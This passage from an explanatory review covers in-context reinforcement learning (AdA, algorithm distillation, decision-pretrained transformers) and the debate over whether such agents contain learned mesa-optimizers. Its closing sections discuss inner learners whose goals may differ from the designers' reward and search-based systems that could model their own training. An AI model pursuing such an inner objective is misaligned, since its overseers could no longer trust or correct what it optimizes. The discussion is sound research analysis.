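AdA is given the number of trials in an episode but showed no sign of using it. Its first-trial scores were the same whether the episode had one trial or eight, although it can sometimes be worth exploring more in the first trial when seven more follow. The team suggest that this may be the best policy for these tasks, or that training discouraged longer-term exploration. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 300 steps away, the length of the longest trial, counted for about 5% of its value.

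To compare AdA with people, the team had 100 players attempt the 30 hand-written single-player tasks after practising on 23 others. AdA's median score and the players' both rose over a similar number of trials. The team's claim that AdA adapts "as quickly as humans" is based on this similar rate of improvement. Some players reported network lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also rescaled the results separately for AdA and for people. AdA's rescaled curve lay above the human one, but rescaling removes differences in overall level, so it can't show which was better at the tasks. The players had also practised on only a few XLand tasks, though they had a lifetime of experience with physical objects.

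People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. In Spacer Tool, two objects must be brought close together, but lifting them or touching them with the body destroys them, so the player has to push them with a third object. XLand's training tasks almost never require this, and AdA still failed after the team guided it through a successful human attempt. AdA did solve a task that people could not, which had fully visible rules but required difficult object handling.

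Demonstrations did help on simpler tasks, even though training had included none. In one, the goal was a yellow cube on the right, but AdA tended to go left towards a black cube for several trials without earning any reward. After one demonstration it reliably went right. The team think training had given it a bias towards black cubes or towards the left, which neither the goal encoding nor repeated failure could quickly overcome.

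The team also trained a larger agent, with 533 million weights, on a mix of single-player and cooperative two-player tasks. It improved with more trials on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. On tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent did much better than one copy with a randomly acting partner, and in recorded episodes the two copies divided the work.

### What the adaptation depends on

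The team varied the parts of the recipe separately, using smaller agents for many of the tests.

| Part varied | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory architecture | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, Transformer-XL | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; attention recovered most of the difference; Transformer-XL did best |
| Choice of tasks | Random, no-op filtering, prioritized level replay | Both curricula did far better than random choice; replay did best, especially with many trials |
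| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave higher scores, and the larger of two models gained more |
| Transformer size | 6 million to 265 million weights | Larger models did better after equal numbers of training steps |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories did better, especially with many trials |
| Distillation | A 265-million-weight transformer with or without a teacher | Without a teacher it did worse than a 23-million-weight model; with one it did better |

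Most of these comparisons used one training run per setting. The team justified this by training one agent five times from different starting weights, which changed its scores very little.

The benefit of a larger model depends on the tasks. When every task took place in the same empty room, performance fell once models had more than 42 million transformer weights. When layouts varied, performance kept rising up to at least 75 million. The models in the two settings had different teachers, so the layouts may not explain the whole difference. The benefit also depends on which computation is counted. With total computation held equal, the best model had about 57 million transformer weights, because larger ones completed far fewer training steps. When only the computation spent on updating weights is counted, larger models still did better.

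Episode length in training also limits how long inner learning continues. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the team trained agents on up to 24 trials and made their memory four times as long, they kept improving in episodes of more than half an hour. As with the RL² maze agent, how long inner learning continues reflects what outer training rewarded.

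### Reward-trained agents since AdA

DeepMind reported AdA in 2023 but did not release the world it was trained in. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) describes a similar open-source agent, a transformer trained on stored experience with a focus on long memory. In a test that required recalling the first observation at the last step, the agent succeeded at lengths up to 10,000 steps, where the GPU ran out of memory. Inner learning needs such recall, but this test involves no improvement by trial and error. On a small key-and-door task that does require trial and error, AMAGO adapted several thousand steps sooner than a transformer trained to imitate another algorithm's learning history.

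AMAGO can also learn tasks whose rewards are too rare to find by chance. If an agent fails to carry out an instruction but achieves something else, training can treat that achievement as the original instruction and recalculate the rewards. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, this let AMAGO learn long sequences such as collecting materials and then making tools.

Another problem is that when one agent trains on very different tasks, games with large scores can dominate the training updates. Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *AMAGO-2* by turning the training targets into categories, so that the size of a game's scores mattered much less. On 45 simulated robot tasks, their agent more than doubled the success rate of the original RL² after the same amount of experience. They thought agents of this kind could already adapt to variations of familiar tasks,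 but that 45 training tasks were too few to teach adaptation to entirely new ones. In a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, a second attempt helped on only a few.

*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) continued this line of work by applying transformer agents trained on recorded experience to competitive Pokémon. *METTA* (2026) still uses AMAGO as a baseline on robot and maze tasks.

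*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a later DeepMind agent for 3D worlds. Unlike AdA, it began as a large pretrained model, Google's Gemini, which DeepMind fine-tuned mainly on recordings of people playing video games. It follows instructions in games it has never seen. It can also acquire new skills when other Gemini models set tasks and score its attempts, but this involves further training, so it is not inner learning in the sense used for AdA.

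*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the RL² objective to language models. It trains a model on total reward over repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and blackjack, then tests it on others, such as Mastermind and mazes. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large pretrained models increasingly show behaviours that once required specially designed training. This makes it harder to tell where inner learning comes from. AdA and its teacher started from random weights and learned from reward alone, but a language model may already be able to learn from its context before it is trained on reward.

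## Algorithm distillation and decision-pretrained transformers

The outer training of RL² and AdA maximized reward. Two other methods produce in-context learners by imitation, training a transformer to predict actions from a dataset. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes the actions from a reinforcement learning algorithm while it is still learning. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the best action for each situation, and calls the resulting model a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT).

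### Imitating an algorithm while it learns

Algorithm distillation starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm. Laskin and colleagues ran it from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history, from the first aimless trials to the last competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, using the loss

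$$
L(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)}\,\middle|\,h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\right)
$$

Here $a_t^{(n)}$ is the source algorithm's action at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is the observation at that step, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. $P_\theta$ is the probability the transformer assigns to that action. In practice, the transformer received only a stretch of several trials because whole histories were too long to process.

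Reward enters this loss only as part of the history that the transformer receives as input. The loss gives a poor action from the first trial the same weight as a good one from the last, and a transformer that went straight to the goal while the source algorithm was still exploring would have a higher loss than one that imitated the exploration.

The transformer still learns to improve, because the source algorithm improved. To predict the next action well, it must infer from the context how good the source algorithm has become and how its behaviour will change next. At test time the weights are frozen and the context starts empty. Each action the transformer chooses is added to the context with its reward, and the next prediction takes both into account. If each prediction is slightly better than the behaviour in the context, performance rises from trial to trial.

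Laskin and colleagues tested this on tasks that an agent cannot identify from its observations alone. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid for 20 steps per trial, observes only its own coordinates and earns a point for each step it spends on an invisible goal. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and gives the point only once. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 6,561 possible combinations of positions. In Watermaze, the agent uses camera images to search a 3D pool for a hidden platform.

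The transformer learned by trial and error in all four environments with its weights frozen. Laskin and colleagues used RL² agents trained on a billion steps of direct interaction as a rough upper bound. The transformer matched them in the grid worlds and came within 13% of them in Watermaze. Training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the key-and-door combinations, so most of the test tasks were new, although the room and its rules were unchanged.

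A test further from the training data used a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. Odd-numbered arms were more likely to give reward 95% of the time during training, while even-numbered arms were more likely to do so 95% of the time at test. A transformer distilled from a UCB algorithm did nearly as well as UCB itself, while RL² adapted less well. This is probably because RL² could get more reward during training by favoring odd-numbered arms. UCB has no built-in preference for those arms, so learning one would do less to help a transformer imitate it.

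### Expert distillation as a control

Laskin and colleagues tested whether these results came from the transformer's long context rather than from the learning recorded in the data. They trained the same architecture, with the same context length, on trials by agents that had already finished learning. They called this method expert distillation.

The resulting network mostly failed to learn in context. Its scores stayed flat or fell in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. An expert goes straight to the goal, so a network trained on its records has no examples of how to search for an unknown goal. The network improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where random starting positions sometimes placed the agent beside the key.

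In another comparison, Laskin and colleagues filled both networks' contexts with part of the source algorithm's history on a new Dark Room task, taken from different stages of its learning. The expert-trained network improved a little and then stayed near the level of the policy in its context. The network trained on learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the policy in its context was better.

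Learning progress in the data therefore matters, and the network has learned to continue an improvement shown in its context. It is less clear how. The network may run something like the source algorithm, or, on the main sceptical reading of the method, it may recognize how far along a familiar learning curve its context lies and produce the next stage.

### How much context and how many tasks it needs

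The source algorithm's policy hardly changes within one trial, so a context shorter than a trial looks like the record of a fixed policy. A short context also prevents the agent from using what it found in the previous trial. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length, the first signs of in-context learning appeared at about one trial, and near-optimal learning required two to four. They suggest that learning can begin at one trial's length because the context still holds most of the previous trial when a new one starts.

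The number of training tasks was just as important. In Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in context on new ones. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 trials, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424, about 18% and 37% of all possible tasks, did best. A recurrent network trained on the same kind of data also learned in context, though less well, so the effect does not depend on using a transformer.

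The transformer also learned new tasks in fewer steps than its source algorithms, partly because they ran many copies of the agent in parallel and pooled their experience, while the transformer learned from the history of a single copy. But the advantage also appeared with a source algorithm that used only one copy. For that test, Laskin and colleagues kept every tenth trial of each history, reducing 2,000 trials to 200. Behaviour in the shortened histories improved about ten times as fast per trial, and the transformer learned to improve faster than the original algorithm.

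The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because it had already trained on histories from about 2,000 similar tasks, while the source algorithm started each task with no knowledge of the environment. The source algorithm still reached slightly higher final scores. Even so, the results with shortened histories show that the inner learner need not learn at the same speed as the algorithm it imitates.

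### Predicting the best action

DPT training doesn't require anyone to record a learner. Lee and colleagues built each training example as follows:

1. Draw a task $\tau$ from the training distribution.
2. Collect a set of interactions with it, $D$. Each entry contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and the actions can be random.
3. Draw a separate query state, $s$.
4. Label the query state with $a^\star$, the best action there in task $\tau$.

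The transformer receives the query state and the interactions but not the identity of the task. Training minimizes

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log M_\theta\left(a^\star\mid s, D_j\right)\right]
$$

where $M_\theta$ is the probability the transformer gives to an action and $D_j$ contains the first $j$ interactions. Because of the sum over $j$, the network practises predicting the best action from little evidence as well as from a lot.

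After training, the network can work from a fixed set of interactions and take the action to which it assigns the highest probability. It can also start with no interactions, sample actions according to its predicted probabilities, and add the results to its context. This second procedure explores because the network's predictions are uncertain, even though the network was not trained to explore.

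The noisy two-armed bandit from the background section shows why. The left arm has paid on three pulls out of four, and the right arm has failed on its only pull. If all payoff probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the right arm is better is 1/7. A perfectly trained DPT therefore gives the right arm a probability of 1/7, and an agent that samples from its output will try that arm one time in seven, as Thompson sampling does.

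### The link to posterior sampling

The general argument has the same form. If the network fits the training distribution exactly, its output is

$$
P(a^\star\mid s,D)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^\star_\tau(a^\star\mid s)
$$

where $P(\tau\mid D)$ is the probability of each task given the evidence and $\pi^\star_\tau$ is the best policy for that task. Drawing an action from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a task from current beliefs and taking the best action for it, which is posterior sampling. The network never has to carry out the two steps separately.

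In tasks with several steps, a network that samples afresh at every step can act inconsistently. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in the left or right corner of a room. An agent using posterior sampling picks one corner and walks there, but the network may step left and then right. In their theorem, Lee and colleagues prevent this by also giving the network the states and actions from the current trial, and by training it on sequences in which every action is optimal. If the first step went left, the network then predicts actions for a task in which left was correct, so it keeps going left.

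With this change, their theorem states that a DPT and posterior sampling produce the same sequences of states and actions with the same probabilities. It requires three assumptions:

- The network fits the training distribution exactly.
- The training data cover every situation in which the network will have to act.
- The actions in $D$ depend only on what had been observed so far, and not on private knowledge of the task.

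The third assumption fails if, for example, whoever collected the data already knew the best arm and pulled it often. The number of pulls would then be evidence of which arm is best, regardless of the rewards. A network trained on such data learns to favor arms with many pulls, which would lead to poor choices once the network chose the pulls itself. Under all three assumptions, it doesn't matter which algorithm collected the interactions, as long as the algorithms could all produce the same datasets.

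The theorem allows Lee and colleagues to borrow known limits on the regret of posterior sampling. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per trial, expected regret after $K$ trials grows no faster than

$$
C\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK}
$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The total grows more slowly than the number of trials, so average regret per trial falls towards zero. $C$ is a limit on how much more probable any task is at test than in training. For a task that could not have occurred in training no finite $C$ exists, and the guarantee lapses.

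The theorem describes an ideal network. Outside bandits, the DPTs that Lee and colleagues trained omitted the extra input from the current trial, so they only approximate the version in the proof. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* that even on bandits, trained DPTs failed tests that every posterior sampler must pass, including when their performance closely matched that of Thompson sampling.

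A perfectly trained DPT would also share Thompson sampling's weakness on the eleven-armed bandit that Wang and colleagues used. It would never pull the informative arm, because that arm would never be the correct label in training.

### What DPTs learned on bandits and in rooms

Lee and colleagues trained a DPT on five-armed bandits with noisy payoffs, where each arm's average payoff was between 0 and 1. Over 500 pulls on new bandits, its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It remained effective when they changed the amount of noise or replaced the continuous payoffs with payoffs of either 0 or 1.

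In another experiment, the payoffs of ten arms depended on two hidden numbers that differed between tasks, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. Thompson sampling collected the training interactions without using this structure. The DPT trained on them had much less regret than Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB, an algorithm that is given the structure. The DPT could outperform Thompson sampling because its training labels were the best arms, not Thompson sampling's choices. As with the linked bandits of Wang and colleagues, outer training could build the shared structure into the weights.

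The navigation tests used a 10-by-10 Dark Room with 100-step trials, and had 80 goals for training and 20 for testing. Given interactions from a random policy that averaged 1.1 points per trial, the DPT averaged 61.5. If the interactions included a visit to the goal, it went directly there. When it gathered its own experience, the DPT solved new tasks faster than a transformer trained by algorithm distillation. It also finished with a higher score than RL², though the RL² agent had trained to adapt within only four trials.

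In a variant with a fixed goal, Lee and colleagues scrambled the effects of the movement actions. From 100 recorded steps, the DPT inferred the best policy for all 20 held-out arrangements. Their test with camera images involved less generalization. The agent had to find which of four coloured boxes gave a reward, and each box had been the rewarded one in training.

### An improving learner or the best action

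| | Algorithm distillation | Expert distillation | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to predict | The source algorithm's next action | A trained expert's next action | The best action in the query state |
| Context during training | A learning history, in order | An expert's trials, in order | Any interactions with the task, usually in any order |
| What the data require | Records of learning from start to finish | A trained expert for each task | A known best action for each label |
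| Source of exploration | Copied from the source algorithm | None in the data | Uncertainty about the best action |

The difference in training targets affects how each network handles poor data. Lee and colleagues found that algorithm distillation did worse than DPT when the context came from a random policy. Algorithm distillation trains a network on learning histories, so the network predicts actions somewhat better than those in its context, while a DPT predicts the best action it can infer.

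*Transformers as Decision Makers (2023)* puts such methods in one framework, where one algorithm collects the interactions and another, the expert, supplies the actions that the transformer learns to predict. In DPT, the expert can use the identity of the task, which the transformer has to infer.

DPT's need for correct labels is a serious restriction, because finding the best action usually requires solving the task first. Lee and colleagues found that labels from a trained reinforcement learning agent worked about as well. They ran PPO for 1,000 trials on each of the 80 training goals, then trained both kinds of transformer on the results. The DPT still did better, so its advantage did not depend on perfect labels.

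Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, argue that algorithm distillation also amounts to posterior sampling. In their derivation, the ideal network averages the source algorithm's actions over the tasks that fit the history:

$$
\pi(a_t\mid x_t)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x_t)\,P_\phi(a_t\mid x_t,M)
$$

Here $x_t$ is the history so far, including the current observation, $M$ is a task and $\phi$ is the source algorithm. The equation is correct, but it gives little reason to think the network infers the task. The source algorithm has access to the task only through its history, so given the full history, its next action does not depend on $M$. Every term in the average is then the same, and the ideal network does what the source algorithm would do. Task inference becomes useful when part of the history is missing, as in the shortened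 contexts that Laskin and colleagues used.

In both methods, reward influences outer training only indirectly, through the data. For algorithm distillation, people chose source algorithms that increase reward, and decision-pretrained transformers learn to predict the best action, which is by definition the one that leads to the most reward.

### Adding a search through predicted outcomes

Algorithm distillation can reproduce a source algorithm's inefficiency along with its ability to learn. Some source algorithms deliberately limit how far each update moves the policy, so they go on taking poor actions after discovering a better option. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, addressed this by training the transformer to predict the consequences of actions as well. Their loss is

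$$
L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{Im}}(\theta)-\lambda\sum_{i,t}\log g_\theta\left(r_t,o_{t+1},R_t\mid o_t,a_t,h_{t-1}\right)
$$

where $L_{\mathrm{Im}}$ is the imitation loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The prediction $g_\theta$ covers the next reward, the next observation and $R_t$, the total reward for the rest of the trial.

Before acting, the system proposes several actions, predicts the outcome of each, and extends the most promising sequences. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward and plans again at the next step. In the grid worlds, it kept the ten best sequences at each stage. For robot tasks, it planned only one action ahead, choosing among ten candidates.

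The table gives success rates, in percent, on five simulated robot tasks with new object and goal positions. IDT, the in-context decision transformer, is a related method that first predicts high-level decisions and then the actions that carry them out.

| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 86 | 88 | 96 | 67 | 73 |
| With planning | 84 | 87 | 97 | 71 | 83 |
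| IDT | 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 76 |
| IDT with planning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

Planning helped most with peg insertion and made almost no difference to algorithm distillation on the first three tasks. When Son and colleagues trained the network to predict consequences but turned off the search, performance fell to about the level of methods without planning, so the gain came from the search rather than the extra training alone. Planning could not compensate for poor histories, however. With a different source algorithm, which Son and colleagues had not tuned for these tasks, success on sweeping and peg insertion was below 5% with or without planning.

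This system meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it searches possible actions for those with the highest predicted reward. But it is not a mesa-optimizer, because Son and colleagues wrote the search and chose its objective themselves.

### Longer histories and more varied tasks

The computation a standard transformer needs grows with the square of its context length, so long learning histories require a lot of it. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba (2025)* uses Mamba, an architecture that processes long sequences with less computation. The paper also warns against relying too heavily on shortened histories, because inner learning becomes unstable if too many trials are missing.

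Ma and colleagues kept the transformer but added a second one that repeatedly compresses older experience into a fixed number of memory vectors. They tested it on a bandit task with 50 pulls, then an interruption of random actions that earned no reward, then 50 more pulls. During training, the interruption always lasted 50 steps. Ordinary algorithm distillation with a short context forgot the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. With a long context, it handled 50-step interruptions but did much worse when they lasted 100 or 200 steps. The agent with compressed memory matched UCB at both of these longer lengths. The long-context network's failure suggests that it had learned to use its history only when it was arranged as in training.

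Run and Ding call the distribution of training histories the critical design variable in algorithm distillation, particularly for tasks that change over time. Filtering out low-scoring trials, for example, could remove the moments that show old evidence is no longer valid.

*Vintix (2025)* extended algorithm distillation by training a single network on tasks from several domains. On its training tasks, the network corrected itself until it performed as well as the agents that had supplied the data. The evidence that it could adapt to new tasks was preliminary and came from training tasks with changed parameters.

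Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) say in *Vintix II* that scaled-up algorithm distillation generalizes to unseen tasks only to a limited extent. They instead trained a DPT on hundreds of tasks from many domains. To produce continuous actions, they used flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples from a desired distribution. Their agent made clear gains on tasks kept out of training. If those tasks could not have occurred in training, DPT's regret guarantee does not cover them, and only such experiments can show how far the inner learning extends.

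## The case that these agents contain learned optimizers

Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of the prefrontal cortex paper and then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, gave the boldest account of these agents in a 2020 podcast interview. He said it seemed almost magical at first that a network with frozen weights could find the better arm of a new bandit. The group started with one learning algorithm, he said, and a second emerged "out of thin air".

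Botvinick thought that a network meeting the three conditions in the 2018 paper will become a learner whether or not anyone intends it: "You can't stop it." Researchers designed other kinds of meta-training specifically to produce networks that adapt. The memory need not be recurrent, because an earlier network with separate memory slots had also worked. He saw no limit on how abstract the inner learning could become, since it doesn't depend on a person designing it.

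This claim is more plausible as one about selection: if learning within a task earns more reward, outer training favours weights that produce such learning. It is too strong as a prediction about any particular network. Only 14 of the 50 networks trained on the Harlow task reached top performance, and AdA failed to adapt when its designers gave it a plain recurrent memory.

Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020) brought the interview to LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Scholl read the result as a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization, and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. The post quoted *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which describes RL² as the closest existing research had come to producing a mesa-optimizer. That paper had asked when learned algorithms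 will be optimizers, and the interview suggested that this happens under ordinary circumstances.

The theory about the brain added to the impression because, if it is right, evolution arrived at the same arrangement as DeepMind's networks. Scholl reports that Botvinick's group looked for a parallel in the brain partly because finding one would suggest that the method could scale to very complex tasks.

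One reader of the popular post called it crazy that learning continues after the weights are frozen, and took this as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid. The reader became less sure after the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that any good policy for such a task must depend on its history.

### The argument in steps

Scholl and the others who found the result significant did not set out a formal argument, but their reasoning comes to roughly this:

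1. With its weights frozen, the network gets better at a new task by trial and error, so its activations or its context must carry the learning.
2. Nobody designed this inner learner. An ordinary training algorithm produced it, because learning within a task earned more reward.
3. The conditions that produced it are common, and larger systems trained on more varied tasks will meet them too.
4. A process that keeps adjusting its behaviour to obtain more reward is an optimizer, even if it doesn't list plans and compare them.
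5. Ordinary training will therefore often produce optimizers that nobody designed.

Experiments have shown that networks can improve at a task while their weights are frozen, and few people dispute this. People disagree about whether the improvement amounts to optimization, and about how much we can learn about larger systems from small networks on bandit tasks. Even if these agents contain learned optimizers, concluding that the optimizers would pursue the wrong objective requires further premises.

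### Why training would build a second learner

Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, began his discussion of Scholl's post by asking what it means to say that an agent has learned reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning is a kind of problem that many different algorithms address. The outer algorithm already estimates the value of actions and uses those estimates to improve behaviour, so he also asked why training would build another such system inside the network instead of simply making those estimates accurate.

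Demski offered two possible reasons. One is that rewards may be so rare that outer training is slow. An inner learner with its own reward function could give itself more frequent feedback. In a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, for example, it might treat each newly explored corridor as a small success. This possibility matters most for the worry about goals, because the inner reward would differ from the one the designers chose. The bandit results don't support it, though, because a bandit gives feedback after every pull.

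The other reason, which Demski thought more likely, is that the outer algorithm's learning rate is too low or can't adjust to circumstances. An inner learner can react faster and change how fast it reacts. The volatile bandit fits this description, although the network may only have recognized which of two familiar conditions it was in. A commenter doubted that adjusting the learning rate would help so much, having seen many schemes for doing so but none that was obviously good.

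The explanation is stronger if it doesn't depend on learning rates. Changing the weights is a clumsy way to track events within a single task. In a bandit task, the agent needs to add one to a count after each pull, and a recurrent network can do something equivalent in its activations. Gradient descent would have to record the same fact by adjusting weights that also store everything else the network has learned.

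In the same discussion, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave the related explanation that an algorithm can be more efficient when it has to solve fewer kinds of problem. Branwen's example was Dactyl, an OpenAI system in which a general reinforcement learning algorithm trained a recurrent network to control a robot hand. The network adapts to variations in the hand probably several orders of magnitude faster than the general algorithm could by retraining it. But the network would be no use for playing the video game Dota 2, which the general algorithm can also learn. This is a good reason to expect inner learners, but it also suggests that they will be narrow, because their speed comes from their narrowness.

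### Hubinger's argument from timing

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, proposed a third reason. Outer training can update the network based on an action only after the network has taken it and the reward has arrived, so if choosing the action well requires learning, the network must do that learning itself.

Hubinger also stated this more formally. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, and suppose every reasonably fast algorithm that comes close to $\pi^*$ has to carry out some operation $f$. If a network performs nearly as well as $\pi^*$, then either the network carries out $f$, or gradient descent does so and puts the result into the weights. Gradient descent changes the weights only after the action, which is too late, so the network must carry out $f$.

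The argument is persuasive for the noisy bandit, because RL² does not update its weights until a batch of episodes is over.

Vlad Mikulik, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, was not convinced that timing was the fundamental reason. In his exchange with Hubinger, reproduced on the AI Alignment Forum page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he pointed out that a designer can have the outer algorithm update the weights after every observation. He expected a recurrent network trained this way on bandits to learn how to learn anyway. Hubinger replied that even then, no update can use the reward from an action before the network has taken it.

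Mikulik agreed with that, but asked whether "taking actions requires learning" meant anything more than that a policy depends on its observations. A network that plays Pong has to observe where the ball is before it moves the paddle, and nobody calls this learning. Hubinger replied that the point was very basic and did not depend on any particular sense of "learning".

Mikulik also doubted that anything worth calling learning could happen within a single step. Learning suggests a lasting change, and an outer algorithm that updates after every observation could have made any change that lasts until the next step. Hubinger offered language modelling as a counterexample, because a model has to work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do and continue accordingly. Mikulik accepted that this is learning in the everyday sense, but said it doesn't follow that the model contains a reinforcement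 learning algorithm.

As Mikulik noted in passing, the argument also requires that gradient descent can't work out every answer in advance and store them all in a table. It could do this for a two-armed bandit with ten pulls. The best next pull depends only on the four counts of successes and failures, and there are just 715 possible combinations of them across the ten decisions. With 100 pulls, as in the 2016 DeepMind experiment, there are about 4.4 million. The DeepMind network had 48 recurrent units, far too few to store such a table, so outer training must have found a more compact computation.

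Hubinger's argument therefore shows that the computation happens inside the network, but not what kind of computation it is. A network that does well on a task must search if the task requires it, but a bandit task requires little more than counting and comparing, so a network can do well on one without searching.

### Search and control

The commenter Nevan Wichers argued that a network could use a simple rule to solve the Harlow task, in which the agent has to find the rewarded image. Nine times in ten, the network would choose the image that had earned the most over the last ten steps, and otherwise it would choose at random. Following this rule doesn't involve scoring possible actions against an objective, so Wichers denied that the result was an example of mesa-optimization.

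Demski answered in *Selection vs Control* that optimization takes more than one form, and distinguished selection from control. In selection, a system can try and discard any number of possibilities before picking one that scores well. In control, a system has to act as events unfold and cannot retry a choice. Thermostats, organisms and missile guidance systems are all controllers. The definition in the 2019 paper covers only selection. If control also counts as optimization, as Demski argues, a network can optimize for reward without any internal search.

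Demski saw some advantages in the narrower definition. A system that searches explicitly may be the most dangerous kind, because it could model the world, including the process that trained it, and use that model to make elaborate plans. But a theory that covers only search could miss real cases. Memorizing the answers a search finds might be faster than searching, so pressure for efficiency could replace the search with a controller that behaves in much the same way.

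The case also has to explain why an inner reinforcement learner should be more worrying than a thermostat. Demski argues that it is more adaptable, because it can find clever behaviour that nobody anticipated in a new situation, whereas a collection of fixed heuristics can do only what training prepared it for. DeepMind's researchers had also suggested that the inner algorithm could be model-based even when the outer one is not. Demski saw this as a step towards the dangerous kind of system, one that models people and its own training. However, the evidence for a model-based inner algorithm came from the two-step task, where a network can appear model-based without planning.

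Another commenter thought Demski was drawing the line in the wrong place. The commenter said that most reinforcement learning algorithms already look like a thermostat placed on top of a model, and that Demski was underestimating what a sufficiently deep thermostat could do. If so, calling the inner learner a controller gives little reassurance.

Another reply to Wichers does not require a broader definition. A network could follow a rule that mostly repeats whichever action has earned the best rewards with very little memory, but that rule is not the optimal way to play. In the discussion under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, one participant cited several papers arguing that meta-trained networks improve on this rule and that their activity tracks the sufficient statistics an ideal Bayesian player would use. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, including Botvinick, likewise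 say in *Meta-learned models of cognition* (2023) that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. This makes it harder to dismiss the inner learner as a crude heuristic, though updating a few counts and looking up the best response is still not a search.

Hubinger and Mikulik, who both co-wrote the 2019 paper and took part in the debate, draw the boundary differently. Hubinger reserves "mesa-optimizer" for systems whose mechanism is search, and wouldn't apply it to a collection of heuristics unless they guided something like a planning process. Mikulik is willing to drop the claim that such agents are optimizers and keep only the claim that their goals will generally be distinct from reward. Improvement within an episode therefore does not establish that a network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger's sense. The label matters less for Mikulik's claim, which still requires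 evidence that the agent has a goal.

### From forecasting the weather to learning

Demski also considered the possibility that there is no second algorithm at all, and used an imaginary weather forecaster to show how hard it is to say where one would begin. The forecaster trains on a long record of sunny and rainy days, and then its weights stay fixed. Demski made the weather more complicated in stages:

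- Rain always lasts exactly two days. The forecaster learns this fact, and nobody would call its predictions learning.
- Rain tends to follow rain, and sun tends to follow sun. A single rainy day now makes the forecaster expect more rain, which looks a little like learning from one example.
- The longer a rainy spell has lasted, the likelier it is to continue. The forecaster gets better at predicting rain as it sees more rainy days, with its weights frozen throughout.
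- The patterns themselves change over time. Sometimes sun and rain alternate, sometimes a sequence such as two days of rain and one of sun repeats, and sometimes long spells become likelier to end. To predict well, the forecaster has to work out which pattern currently holds.

At every stage, the forecaster is a fixed function that predicts the next day from the previous ones, but by the last stage it has begun to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski suggested that beyond some level of variety, it may be easier for training to find one general way of adapting than to learn every pattern separately, and that the forecaster might then count as mesa-optimization.

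The example partly supports both readings of in-context learners. It shows that a good predictive model can produce everything that impressed readers of the interview, so the bandit results don't require a separate inner algorithm. It also leaves no obvious point where progress would stop. If networks that recognize familiar patterns and networks that learn new ones lie on a continuous scale, more varied training could move a system along it without anyone noticing. Demski was asked where the reinforcement learning agents belonged on this scale and had no idea.

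Demski originally called the emergence of inner learning significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common in existing systems. After Shah's criticism, Demski revised this to a small amount of evidence, and admitted to not having read the paper closely enough to see that it used tasks as simple as bandits. Demski had previously thought of misaligned inner objectives as a rare and unforeseeable event, but still came away expecting them to be considerably more common. A system that only recognizes its task is tightly constrained by what it saw in training, while one that learns as it goes is less so, and Demski saw no reason why systems would stop moving toward learning.

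That is a reasonable way to change one's mind, but it means the most careful version of the case depends mainly on an argument about what training leads to. The experiments illustrate this argument more than they confirm it.

### Algorithm distillation as a proof of concept

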